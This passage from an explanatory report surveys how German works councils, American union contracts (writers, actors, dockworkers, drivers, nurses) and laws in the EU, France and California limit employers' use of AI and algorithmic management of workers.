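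| Damage | An employee is liable only for deliberate harm |
| Checks | The council can check at any time that the employer is keeping to the agreement, and can hire experts at the employer's expense |
| Complaints | Employees can report unclear results, excessive work or wrongly assigned tasks, and the company must correct any violation |

The joint commission has two members from the council, two from management, and the company's data protection officer. It only makes recommendations. If a vote is tied, the commission votes again within two weeks, and after that the council and management have to settle the matter themselves.

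The molders at Watertown would have welcomed the terms on time standards. An employer setting cycle times must use a recognized method, let the council take part whenever anyone times a job, and get the council's agreement on the result. Employees can dispute a time they think is wrong. The employer must also give people enough time to check the AI's output.

The weakness is that a council can force an employer to accept only some of these terms. The model rests partly on section 87, which lets the conciliation committee impose rules on monitoring, and partly on section 88, which covers voluntary agreements such as the promise not to lay anyone off. Ranft and Wannöffel warn that even on time standards, the council's rights are secure only where pay depends on measured performance, so an employer who pays by the hour could refuse that clause. A council might still get it by bargaining over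 monitoring at the same time, much as councils seem to have done over robots.

If managers discipline someone using data they obtained in breach of the agreement's monitoring terms, the discipline has no effect and they must reverse it. This addresses the problem at the German food-delivery company where the council believed supervisors were using tracking data informally, though an employee would still have to find out where the manager got the information.

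Advisers to employers, like Telekom's council, dislike having a separate agreement for each tool. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for heads of personnel, recommends agreements on categories of use, because companies soon replace individual tools. Unions face the same negotiations as employers of their own staff. According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, IG Metall, which has 2,500 employees, first tried out AI with its staff. It then made binding agreements that are meant to expand the use of AI in some areas and prevent it in others.

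### How many councils have an agreement

The best figures come from two telephone surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies digital technology. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack 2026) reports answers from managers at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and from works council members at 224 and 233 of those companies. All the companies had a works council and at least 50 employees. The researchers chose industries that were likely to use AI and deliberately included many large companies, so the results show how councils fare where they exist, in fairly favorable conditions.

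Between the two surveys, the share of companies using AI in regular operations rose from 50 to 62 percent. The table below shows percentages of the councils that answered, and some questions went only to councils in companies that used AI.

| Reported by works councils | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agreement on AI | 4 companies (2%) | 31 companies (13%) |
| Agreement on IT systems that also covers AI | 25% | 37% |
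| Enough information from managers to understand the AI in use | 25% | 37% |
| Sufficient opportunities for training | 42% | 57% |
| No steps taken to build up knowledge of AI | 70% | 51% |
| Used the right to an outside expert on AI | 16% | 17% |
| Dispute with managers over what counts as AI | 22% | 28% |

Part of the rise from 4 agreements to 31 could reflect a different mix of companies in the second survey. But the number also rose among the 160 companies surveyed in both years, from 2 to 12, so the growth is real. Most companies that use AI still have no specialized agreement.

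Councils have gained less in expertise. Only about one in six had used their right to an outside expert on AI, and councils found it harder to get outside advice in 2025 than in 2024. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that councils now need advice about particular systems, which is scarcer than general advice. They also think money is one reason for the disputes over what counts as AI. Councils have an easier route to an expert only for AI, so a manager who calls a program ordinary software may avoid paying for an expert.

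Councils did not get involved earlier either. In 2025, 53 percent said they took part when the company introduced new technology and 44 percent when it checked how people used it, but only 35 percent said they took part in planning it. None of these figures had changed significantly since 2024. About half of the councils had no regular part in any stage and had to fight for rights that the law already gave them. These councils and their employers argued over the length of trials, the use of outside experts, and the monitoring of performance.

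### The OECD experiment

Employees accepted AI more readily in companies that involved their council, but the survey can't show whether involving the council was the reason. Companies with good labor relations may find it easier both to involve the council and to gain acceptance for AI. An OECD working paper, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, tested consultation more directly in a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms.

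The researchers built a simulation of an algorithmic management system and varied its design in ways that affected the firm's productivity and job quality. In a warehouse, for instance, a designer might let the software choose each picker's next order or let the picker choose from several, and the second design might be a little slower. Workers, managers and works council members discussed the design together and agreed on one that they thought would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the jobs.

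The experiment shows that the two sides can find such a design when they sit down with a working model. This is useful because unions and employers often assume that any gain in job quality reduces output. But the productivity result is the participants' own judgment, and nobody measured output with the agreed system running on a factory floor. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore overstate the result when they say that consultation preserved the gains. The paper calls for studies with more participants, in more industries and countries.

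### Where councils' powers run out

A council that hears about a system after the company has bought it can still refuse consent to monitoring, but it has lost the best chance to change the design. Yet the council often can't check whether a system collects personal data until after the purchase. The Hans Böckler Foundation's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* proposes that a moderator bring the council and the developers together while the specification is still being written.

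Much AI also comes as new features in software the company already has, such as the Copilot assistant in Microsoft 365. In principle the council can object to a new feature that monitors people, but it has to notice the feature first. The model agreement would require employers to have their AI suppliers document every change and update.

Small councils have the least time for this. In IG Metall's "Arbeit 2020" project, consultants and union officials held up to ten workshops at each of nearly 100 companies to help councils deal with digital technology. The project produced about 20 agreements, mostly on the council's right to take part in later projects. Researchers disagree about whether councils need to do more than react to management's plans. In the studies that Haipeter and colleagues review, one researcher calls the usual approach of waiting for those plans "disastrous", while another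 group thinks councils protect jobs and limit monitoring quite effectively that way.

Courts have also ruled that some uses of AI don't need a works council's consent. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court ruled on a manufacturer that had published guidelines letting employees use ChatGPT in a web browser, with accounts they opened and paid for themselves. Its group works council asked the court to make the company block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines, and the court refused. OpenAI might record what employees typed, but the employer couldn't see those records, so the court found no monitoring that would need consent under section 87, no. 6. It also held that the guidelines covered how employees did their work, which an employer can decide alone, and not their general conduct at the workplace.

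This was a lower court's decision in urgent proceedings, and it would probably not help a company that bought its own ChatGPT accounts, since the company could see who used them. But the reasoning resembles the 1994 decision on stopwatches. In both cases the council's right depended on whether a technical system gave the employer a record of the worker, not on how the technique changed the work. If people using private accounts write reports twice as fast, their manager may come to expect twice as many, and no. 6 gives the council no say in that.

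Simmons & Simmons report that three regional labor courts, in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg, have held that employees at a site cannot validly elect their own works council if the site has no human management. An app that assigns jobs, plans shifts and takes sick notes does not meet this requirement. The employees may still belong to a larger unit that has a council, but that council's members may work far away and know little about the app. An employer who hands a site manager's work to software may thus leave the site without its own council, which would have had a say over that software.

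So far, managers' decisions have been automated mostly in companies that run their business through an app. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) found much less of this automation in conventional companies, where managers, engineers, data scientists and worker representatives argued over what a system was for, what data it collected and how the company used the data.

### The dispute over delay

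Employers complain, with some justification, that codetermination slows them down. A trial under the model agreement can last six months, and the supplier may have replaced the software by then. The CHRO Association also warns that a bad agreement ties a company to terms that are hard to keep.

There is little evidence that works councils generally hold AI back. Every company in the Weizenbaum surveys had a council, yet AI use at these companies rose quickly. Sixty-two percent of the council members said that AI made their companies more productive, compared with 76 percent of managers. Managers named data protection and data quality as their main difficulties with AI. But the surveys did not measure how long companies waited for their councils' consent, and some may have waited a very long time. Telekom's experience suggests that much of the delay comes from negotiating over each system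 separately, which the two sides can avoid without weakening the council's rights.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, which runs until September 2028, may provide better evidence. It combines German company records with new surveys of employers to find out whether works councils affect which kinds of AI a company adopts and how it uses them.

Ernesto Klengel, who directs a labor law institute at the Hans Böckler Foundation, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* (2026) that councils are doing their best to limit the risks of AI but will need standards that apply beyond a single company. Employers, by contrast, have proposed restricting councils' rights. In September 2026, dpa-AFX's *IG Metall* (2026) reported that the union IG Metall had rejected those proposals.

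The national federations of unions and employers tried to write a joint paper on AI that year. In December, *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reported that they had agreed on what AI could do for the economy but not on the role of codetermination. Covington had expected the two sides to propose changes to the law. Unless they reach an agreement, the government will have to decide on its own how much of the councils' power to keep.

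## What have unions without a legal veto won on AI?

American unions cannot call in a conciliation committee when an employer wants new software, but since 2023 several have negotiated contract terms on AI and automation.

### The writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents writers for American film and television. When it asked for limits on AI in 2023, the studios offered a yearly meeting about technology, according to the Authors Guild. The writers struck for 148 days (Coyle, 2023) and won a new article in their contract.

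The article, which the WGA (2023) published in full, is mostly about money. If a studio hires a writer to fix a screenplay that a person drafted, it owes only a rewrite fee, which is much lower than the fee for a screenplay. If a program produced the draft, the contract requires the studio to tell the writer so and to pay at least the minimum for a whole screenplay, plus the extra sum that goes to a writer who starts from nothing. The program's draft also doesn't count toward the writing credit.

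Studios may therefore generate as many drafts as they like, but they must still pay the first writer they hire the full rate. The rule covers only AI material that nobody has published before, and the studios promised not to publish material to get around it. A company can't make a writer use a program that writes, though it can require a plagiarism checker. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent. If the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss the company's current and planned use of AI.

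The 2026 talks changed little of this. They took about three weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and there was no strike. The guild's main concern was its health fund, which had suffered as jobs disappeared and medical costs rose. On AI, the WGA kept the 2023 terms and added one. A company that licenses members' scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the deal and any payment to writers. The guild can't block the license, and the company doesn't have to pay the writers. The contract runs until May 2030.

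### The actors' contract

Actors have more reason than writers to want a right of consent, because a studio can copy a face and a voice. They also struck in 2023, for 118 days, and won rules on "digital replicas", or computer-made copies of a performer. Studios generally needed the performer's consent to use one, but the rules had gaps, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, closed several of them in 2026.

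The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes to the 2023 contract. That contract let a studio use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the actor, but studios will need consent for productions that start shooting from July 2027. A replica built from the film's own footage now has the same protection as one built from a scan. A producer that uses a replica the actor already had must pay at least the minimum daily rate, where before the two sides simply bargained over the price. Producers may not use replicas to replace striking actors.

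Characters that copy nobody in particular, which the contract calls "synthetics", are harder to control because the studio has no one to ask for consent. In 2023 producers agreed only to notify the union and bargain before using one. In 2026 they also declared that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a replica. If a producer breaks these promises, the union can take the producer to arbitration and ask for more than an actor would have earned in the part.

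SAG-AFTRA argues that the contract's terms will confine synthetics to a handful of cases. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that critics see little constraint in them. Members can't strike over the issue until 2030. The wording supports the critics, because an arbitrator may have to decide whether a film is more valuable for having cost less to make, and a generated character with a human voice falls outside the definition. Of the members who voted, 91 percent approved the contract, but turnout was only 19 percent.

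### The port contract

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have the most detailed terms. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days in October 2024 and signed a six-year contract the following March. The contract covers 24,000 workers in 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

The *Master Contract*, published by the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), contains three outright bans that last until September 2030. Employers may not use terminals or container-handling equipment that run without any human interaction, operate ship-to-shore cranes remotely, or use AI or other automation to do clerks' work.

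Other new technology has to go through a procedure. Before buying it, the employer must describe its effects and propose staffing to a joint committee. The employer and the local union then have 120 days to agree, and the committee has another 30 to settle whatever they could not. Anything still open goes to an arbitrator, whose decision binds both sides. (The two sides can skip all this for minor technology that doesn't affect jobs.)

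A terminal can therefore introduce new remote-controlled cranes to stack containers once it has been through the procedure. It must keep at least one operator for each crane whenever it is loading ships and serving trucks at the same time.

This is close to what German law gives a works council over monitoring software, since the employer has to wait and a neutral outsider breaks the deadlock. The dockworkers got it by contract, so they will have to win it again in 2030. They may also have given up a stronger protection. Their previous contract, quoted in Fortune (2024), barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections. Under the new one, an employer who can't get agreement can get an arbitrator's award.

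### Drivers, nurses and casino workers

At the delivery company UPS, the Teamsters union was more concerned with cameras. Its 2023 contract, which covers about 340,000 people, bars the company from filming drivers with cameras that face them. An older clause says that UPS can't fire a driver on satellite-tracking data alone, except for dishonesty. Teamsters members also have first claim on any job that new technology creates. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025), a survey of union terms on technology, credits the camera limits to a strike, but the two sides settled about a week before the strike deadline.

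TechEquity describes several other terms of this kind. Contracts at ActBlue, a political fundraising company, and for Accenture's Google Help workers forbid software that records keystrokes and mouse movements. Las Vegas casinos must pay severance to workers who lose their jobs to new technology. One NewsGuild contract prohibits job cuts due to AI. In Columbus, Ohio, the transit agency needs the union's consent to introduce driverless vehicles, which is the closest any of these unions has come to a veto.

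Nurses mostly want a person to make the final decision. A program might rate a patient as low risk, and the hospital might then assign fewer nurses to the ward, even though the nurse at the bedside can see that he is getting worse. In a survey by the union National Nurses United, which TechEquity cites, nurses reported that AI was overriding their judgment in such ways. Almost 15,000 nurses in New York City struck in January 2026, and their settlements included safeguards on AI. A right to overrule the program will be most useful to nurses who don't have to justify each use to a manager.

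### Which terms could a company break unseen?

| Kind of term | Example | Could the employer break it unseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Studios must report deals to license scripts for AI training | Yes. Only the studio and the AI company need know of the deal |
| Consent | Actors must agree to dubbing with a replica | Hardly. Anyone can watch the film |
| Limits on monitoring | No recording of keystrokes | Yes, until a manager uses the data |
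| Human decision-maker | No firing on tracking data alone | Partly. A manager can look for a second reason |
| Job guarantee | One operator for each crane | Hardly. Workers can count the operators |
| Share of gains | Advertisers pay extra for using a replica | Only by hiding the replica or falsifying the accounts |

Some of the newer terms are much harder to police than stopwatches in a navy yard, which were easy to see. The writers' rule on AI drafts is probably the hardest. A producer can generate an outline at home, retype it and hand it to a writer as his own notes. The guild relies on its members to notice. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026) asks them to report any AI they come across at work and tells them to refuse if anyone wants an AI program to transcribe their pitch. The guild also kept its legal right to demand information, which unions once used to get the time-study records, but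 it has to suspect something before it can ask a useful question.

Unions can fail to notice even a large piece of equipment. In June 2024 the ILA said it had recently discovered an automatic gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, that let trucks in and out without its members. According to sources in FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?*, the gate had been there since 2008, and whether it broke the contract was in dispute.

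The new port contract seems to take account of this, and its terms are much stronger than any in Hollywood. Some clerks now have read-only access to the terminal's software, so they can see who has changed what. The union may demand an audit by an outsider whom both sides choose. An employer in breach pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for the workers, and if it refuses to admit the breach, the union may withhold labor in the middle of the contract.

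### Why employers agreed

The dockworkers have bargaining power because cargo has to pass through the terminals where they work. Even a very small group can have this power. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen, roughly 2 percent of the workforce at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, were negotiating a contract. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reports that, according to the employers, a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo.

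Writers and actors have no such bottleneck, and studios can keep releasing finished material for months, so their strikes took longer to hurt the studios. This is partly why the strikes lasted so long. But audiences know actors' faces, and a studio that replaced a popular actor with a copy would face objections from the audience as well as the union. The strikes still seem to have mattered. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* notes that minimum rates rose 7 percent in the first year after the 2023 strike, but only 3 percent in the first year of the 2026 deal. Writers' work had also become scarcer by then, and a union whose members need work is in a poor position to threaten a strike.

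AI can weaken a strike directly. If call center agents walk out but software still answers the simple calls, customers with simple questions notice nothing, and the employer can hold out longer. The actors' ban on using replicas during a strike is meant to prevent something similar. But according to the talent agents' summary, the ban covers only copies of real performers, so it may not stop a studio from finishing a scene with a synthetic performer.

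### Workers with no contract

Union contracts cover only about 6 or 7 percent of private-sector workers in the United States. The rest would have to organize before they could bargain over AI, and employers can use their software to make organizing harder.

The best-studied case is Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted against a union in 2021 by 1,798 to 738. The sociologist Teke Wiggin interviewed people who worked there and found that the devices that assigned their tasks also delivered the company's anti-union messages, and that managers enforced the productivity rules less strictly during the campaign. They could do this because managers decide which gaps between scans to excuse.

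Companies can also use software to predict where workers might unionize. In 2020 it emerged that Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, was scoring its stores by their risk of unionizing, using figures such as staff turnover and the distance to the nearest union.

The Bessemer study does not show that software decided the vote. Amazon also used ordinary methods, such as compulsory meetings, and the federal labor board ordered a second election because the company had arranged for a mailbox outside the warehouse. The margin was wide enough that the union might have lost anyway.

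### Insiders and outsiders

Economists often object that such contracts protect people who already have good jobs and shift the costs to everyone else. The port contract provides some evidence for this. Its top hourly rate will rise from $39 to $63 over six years. In the contract's first year, new hires started at $27, or 60 percent of the $45 top rate. In the last year, they will start at $30, or 48 percent of the $63 top rate. Workers with enough hours reach the top rate after four years, but the gap between starting and top pay is growing.

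The employers also pay a royalty, dating from 1960, on containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack, and the money goes to the workers as extra pay. This gives workers a share of the gains from a new technology and has lasted longer than any ban on stopwatches, but shippers presumably pass some of the cost on to their customers. During the 2024 strike, the essayist Noah Smith warned that keeping automation out of the ports would hurt the wider economy, according to EconoTimes' *2024 U.S. Port Strike Put Automation Ban Alongside Wage Talks*.

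The actors' dubbing rule has a subtler version of the same problem. A star in Los Angeles can now refuse to let a replica dub her into Spanish, or ask for money to allow it. If she agrees, a voice actor in Madrid loses the job, and the contract gives him no say and no fee. The writers' terms are better in this respect, because the minimum fee goes to the first writer the studio hires, even a beginner.

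Excluding less protected workers can also weaken the union itself, because unions tend to achieve more on AI when they include these workers and employers can't easily move the work elsewhere. In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (2025), Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues explain that laws setting minimum standards, agreements that cover a company's suppliers, and skills that are hard to find elsewhere can all make it harder to move work. The research rests on case studies, so it is better at showing how these conditions helped than at measuring how much.

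Hyundai's South Korean union may soon find out how much it matters that an employer can move work elsewhere. In January 2026 the union declared that no humanoid robot would enter its plants without an agreement between the union and the company. It is among the strongest unions in the car industry, and a strike at its plants in Ulsan would be expensive for Hyundai. But Hyundai plans to use the robots first at a factory in the U.S. state of Georgia, starting in 2028, and the union has no members there.

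## What do laws on workplace algorithms add?

The workers at Hyundai's Georgia factory, like most American workers, have no union contract, so they have only legal protections. Several states now regulate the pace that warehouses can demand, and a French regulator has applied data protection law to Amazon's scanners. The EU and California have also passed rules on decisions that software makes or recommends, though some of these rules are not yet in force.

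### Warehouse quotas

California's AB 701, which took effect in 2022, is the closest thing in modern American law to a rule about time study. It covers employers with at least 100 workers in one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. They must give each new worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks per hour and the discipline for missing it. A worker who suspects that a quota breaks the law can ask for the last 90 days of records on her own speed.

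According to a California Legislature summary, a quota may not keep workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom (including a reasonable time to walk there) or following safety rules. Employers may not punish anyone for missing a quota that prevents any of these. A picker with a quota of 200 items an hour falls 20 items behind during a six-minute trip to the bathroom. If the quota leaves no room for the trip, her manager may not discipline her for the missing 20.

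The law sets no maximum pace, however. A quota of 420 items an hour is lawful if people can meet it, take their breaks and work safely. A worker would need something close to her own time study to prove that they can't.

California's best-known case was about disclosure. In May 2024 the labor commissioner cited Amazon for failing to give workers written quotas at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* reports 46,697 violations at one site and 12,320 at the other, at $100 each, for a total of $5,901,700. According to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, the violations affected nearly 3,000 workers over about six months, so the penalty came to roughly $2,000 a worker.

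Amazon appealed. It said that it had no fixed quotas and that its managers judged workers over a long period against the rest of the site (Fortune, 2024). A law that depends on disclosure is hard to apply to such a system, because if managers warn the slowest 5 percent, nobody can write down the required number in advance. A worker who speeds up also only pushes a colleague into the bottom group. The state still treated the comparison as a quota, which seems right, since an employer could otherwise escape the law by never setting a figure.

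The commissioner has not used the law often. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), the office imposed $7.8 million in penalties under it between September 2023 and June 2024, three-quarters of that on Amazon.

New York's law, in force since June 2023, has similar terms. It also lets a worker ask for combined speed figures for people doing similar work at the same site, so she can see whether she is slow or the target is too high. Oregon and Washington have also passed such laws.

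### Amazon's scanners in France

The French data protection regulator, CNIL, examined the workings of the system in more depth than California did. After press reports and complaints from employees, it inspected Amazon's French logistics company and two of its warehouses in November 2019. It fined the company €32 million in December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the regulator objected to three indicators the software calculated from workers' scans. Amazon took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which accepted all three indicators on December 23, 2025.

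| Indicator | What sets it off | CNIL's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting items on shelves | It watches every item to the second | It helps to find handling errors and does not make anyone work faster |
| Idle time | No scan for more than ten minutes | Workers might have to justify any pause | Ten minutes is a long pause, and the indicator ignores legal breaks |
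| Latency | A shorter pause in scanning, of one to ten minutes | The same | It covers only the minutes around scheduled breaks |

The first indicator flags people for working too fast, so it would probably flag the man who scanned one book ten times and then shelved the whole pile.

The court agreed with CNIL that Amazon kept too much data for too long. Under EU law, an employer must show that it needs the personal data it keeps. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Amazon could not show why it needed every indicator on every worker for 31 days. CNIL thought weekly totals were enough for planning, training and appraisals. According to ACA-Europe's digest of national rulings, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the court called the breach serious negligence but cut the fine to €15 million.

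So French managers may still measure long pauses, but they must be able to justify how long they keep the figures. Employers elsewhere in Europe can also compare their own systems with the one in the ruling. The court's reasoning relied on the ten-minute threshold, so a system that required workers to explain a pause after two minutes, as some American pickers described, might fare worse.

Neither CNIL nor the court decided whether the work was too fast. CNIL accepted that Amazon's business and its high targets could justify the scanners. Aloisi and De Stefano argue more generally that an employer can obey every data protection rule and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. The case also took six years from inspection to judgment, and many of the workers whose scans CNIL examined in 2019 had presumably left their jobs by then.

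### Automated decisions in Europe

Amazon's fine came under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. It requires employers to tell people what data they collect and why. A worker can ask for a copy of her data and object to some uses of it. She also has the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. This right has exceptions, but even then she can usually ask for a person to review her case.

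European data protection law restricts significant decisions made by software alone, so it matters how much staff contribute. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled on a case brought by drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found the staff's role little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain how the decisions were made. The drivers won with the support of a drivers' union and a campaign group, but they had to go to court to get that explanation.

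The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on suppliers as well as employers. It classifies AI as "high-risk" if it selects job applicants, helps decide on promotion or dismissal, assigns tasks according to people's behavior or traits, or evaluates their performance. Suppliers must test these systems and document how they work. Employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, assign a competent person to oversee it, and stop using it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them.

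Under the 2024 text, these duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so what employers must do today depends on whether that proposal became law.

Since February 2025, the act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would stop a call center from scoring an agent's tone of voice, but probably not from scoring a transcript of the same call.

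The act covers only AI, and its definition leaves out programs that simply follow rules written by people. A warehouse rate is just items divided by hours, so the act may not cover the software that calculates it, although that software probably puts more pressure on workers than many systems the act does cover.

The Platform Work Directive has no such gap, but it covers only people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. On that day, the Commission was still urging them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

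The directive gives platform workers stronger protections than ordinary employees have. Platforms must explain their automated systems to workers and their representatives. Only a human may close a worker's account. The worker can then demand written reasons and a review, and the company has two weeks to answer. Worker representatives may bring in an expert when the company consults them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert. If a platform's regular review finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it.

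Couriers may therefore end up with clearer rights against software than warehouse employees. But couriers have often had no works council or union contract, so many may have no representative to call in the expert.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed its first bill on automated decisions, SB 7, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), it would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people, and from using software to punish union activity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 13. According to HR Dive, he complained that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

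Newsom's objection to the notices was reasonable. A shop that used a simple program to plan shifts might have had to send its staff the same kind of notice as a warehouse that used software to decide whom to fire. People who get many such notices stop reading them.

The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, in 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored it, and the state Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, citing compliance costs and penalties. McNerney said the bill would not ban such software but would keep a person involved in critical decisions. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

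The bill shrank further on its way through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which keeps the successive summaries, shows what went.

| | Earlier drafts | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| What a worker can ask for | A copy of the last 12 months of her data | A description of her data |
| Who can sue | The worker, or a public prosecutor | A public prosecutor |
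| Labor commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |

The last two changes probably matter most, because a worker whose employer breaks the law must now persuade a busy public office to take up her case. The labor commissioner can order an employer to reinstate a worker, which helps her far more than the $500 civil penalty for each violation.

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, describes the procedure. Suppose a warehouse's software reports that a picker had 130 minutes without a scan this week and recommends dismissal. If her manager relies mainly on that report, someone must corroborate it, and the company may not use it if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the company dismisses her, it must tell her that it relied mainly on software, that a person checked the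 result, whom she can contact, and how to get a description of her data.

This procedure has two weak points. A manager can say that he relied mainly on his own judgment, in which case the company owes the picker neither the check nor the notice. And the reviewer may corroborate the report with the same data that produced it. If a stopped conveyor caused the 130-minute gap in her scans, rereading the scan log won't reveal that. A careful reviewer would ask the picker or her supervisor, but the law makes it easier for the picker to insist on this only if she knows that the software was involved.

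The law also covers less than its supporters' examples suggest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) described a company whose AI cameras marked delivery drivers down when other cars cut them off, so they lost their bonuses. SB 947 requires a human check only for discipline and dismissal, and an employer could argue that a lost bonus is neither.

On the other hand, its definition of software is much broader than the EU's. It covers scores produced by statistics and data analysis as well as by AI, so it probably covers the picker's rate. A union may waive the law in its contract if the contract protects members from algorithmic management. Strong unions can then bargain for something better, but a weak one might trade the protection away.

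Newsom signed several related bills the same day. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers must say in legally required mass layoff notices whether AI was a substantial cause, and they generally may not use surveillance technology in bathrooms. The state also restricted AI that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, called it a "breakthrough moment" in Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026), though she thought much remained to be done.

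### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission has been preparing a law, the Quality Jobs Act, that could close the gap between couriers and everyone else. One of its main parts is a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission opened a second round of consultation on the act in July 2026, and at the end of November its executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. Adoption would make it a formal proposal, which the European Parliament and national governments would then have to negotiate.

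Aloisi and De Stefano, both labor lawyers, want it to cover every kind of software and every sector. Employers would have to assess a system's risks before and throughout its use, suspend it if it did harm, and remain responsible for software they bought from someone else. Workers would get an independent human review, and unions could bargain over a system's introduction and design instead of hearing about it shortly before installation.

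Employers' organizations have generally replied that the GDPR and the AI Act already cover the subject and that European companies need fewer rules. This is reasonable for recruitment software, which both laws cover, but much weaker for a work target that is simply too high, which neither law usefully addresses. The overlap is also partly an argument for a separate workplace act, since one set of workplace rules might be easier to follow than several partial ones.

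Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union federations, told Demokraatti (*Pomoni on algoritmi*, 2026) that she feared the political climate would weaken the reform.

### Who can use what the laws disclose

| Law | Who must be told | Who may object | Who can stop a system or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse quota laws | Each worker | The worker | A court can suspend an unlawful quota |
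| GDPR | Each person whose data the employer uses | The worker, or a group acting for her | The data protection regulator or a court |
| AI Act | Affected workers and their representatives, before use | Anyone can complain to the authorities | The national authorities. The employer must suspend a dangerous system |
| Platform Work Directive | Workers and their representatives, and the authorities on request | The worker, who can demand a review | The platform, after its own review, and the authorities |
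| SB 947 | An employee whom the employer disciplines or dismisses mainly on software's advice | The employee | The reviewer can reject one result, but not the system |

Enforcement is easiest when an inspector doesn't need to understand the software. California's labor commissioner only had to find that workers had no written quota. CNIL had to understand Amazon's indicators, and it did, down to the 1.25-second cutoff. But those indicators were simple thresholds that an official could explain in a sentence. It may be impossible to explain so briefly why a call center's AI gave an agent 62 out of 100.

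The AI Act gives national authorities the right to see a supplier's technical documents and, in limited cases, its source code, which is more than any works council can demand. But an official who has the code may not be able to say why the system gave an agent a score of 62, and would learn more by running the same calls through the system with the accents changed. Most suppliers of employment software check their own compliance, so an authority may not look at a system until somebody complains.

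The laws also differ on how employers should handle records to protect workers. The French court thought 31 days was too long for Amazon to keep every indicator on every worker, while California entitles a picker to 90 days of her own data because she may need it to dispute a warning. An employer could satisfy both aims by storing the detailed records where the worker can get them but her manager cannot, though neither law requires this.

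These laws cover far more people and many more uses than the 1915 rider, which kept stopwatches out of government shops. The GDPR alone covers nearly every workplace in the EU. But while a molder could see a stopwatch, a warehouse picker can't see the algorithm behind her scanner, and everything these laws give her depends on a document that her employer writes.

The effect of a notice therefore depends largely on who receives it. When a German employer tells a works council about a new AI system, as the AI Act requires, the council can use the notice to demand terms, because German law lets it refuse consent to monitoring. In a workplace with no representatives, the same notice goes to individual employees, who can ask for an explanation or write to a regulator. A warehouse worker who gets a written quota on her first day learns how fast she has to work, but she can't do much about it without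 knowing how fast the others work and having somebody to take her side.

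## Could similar bodies oversee AI developers and AI that affects the public?

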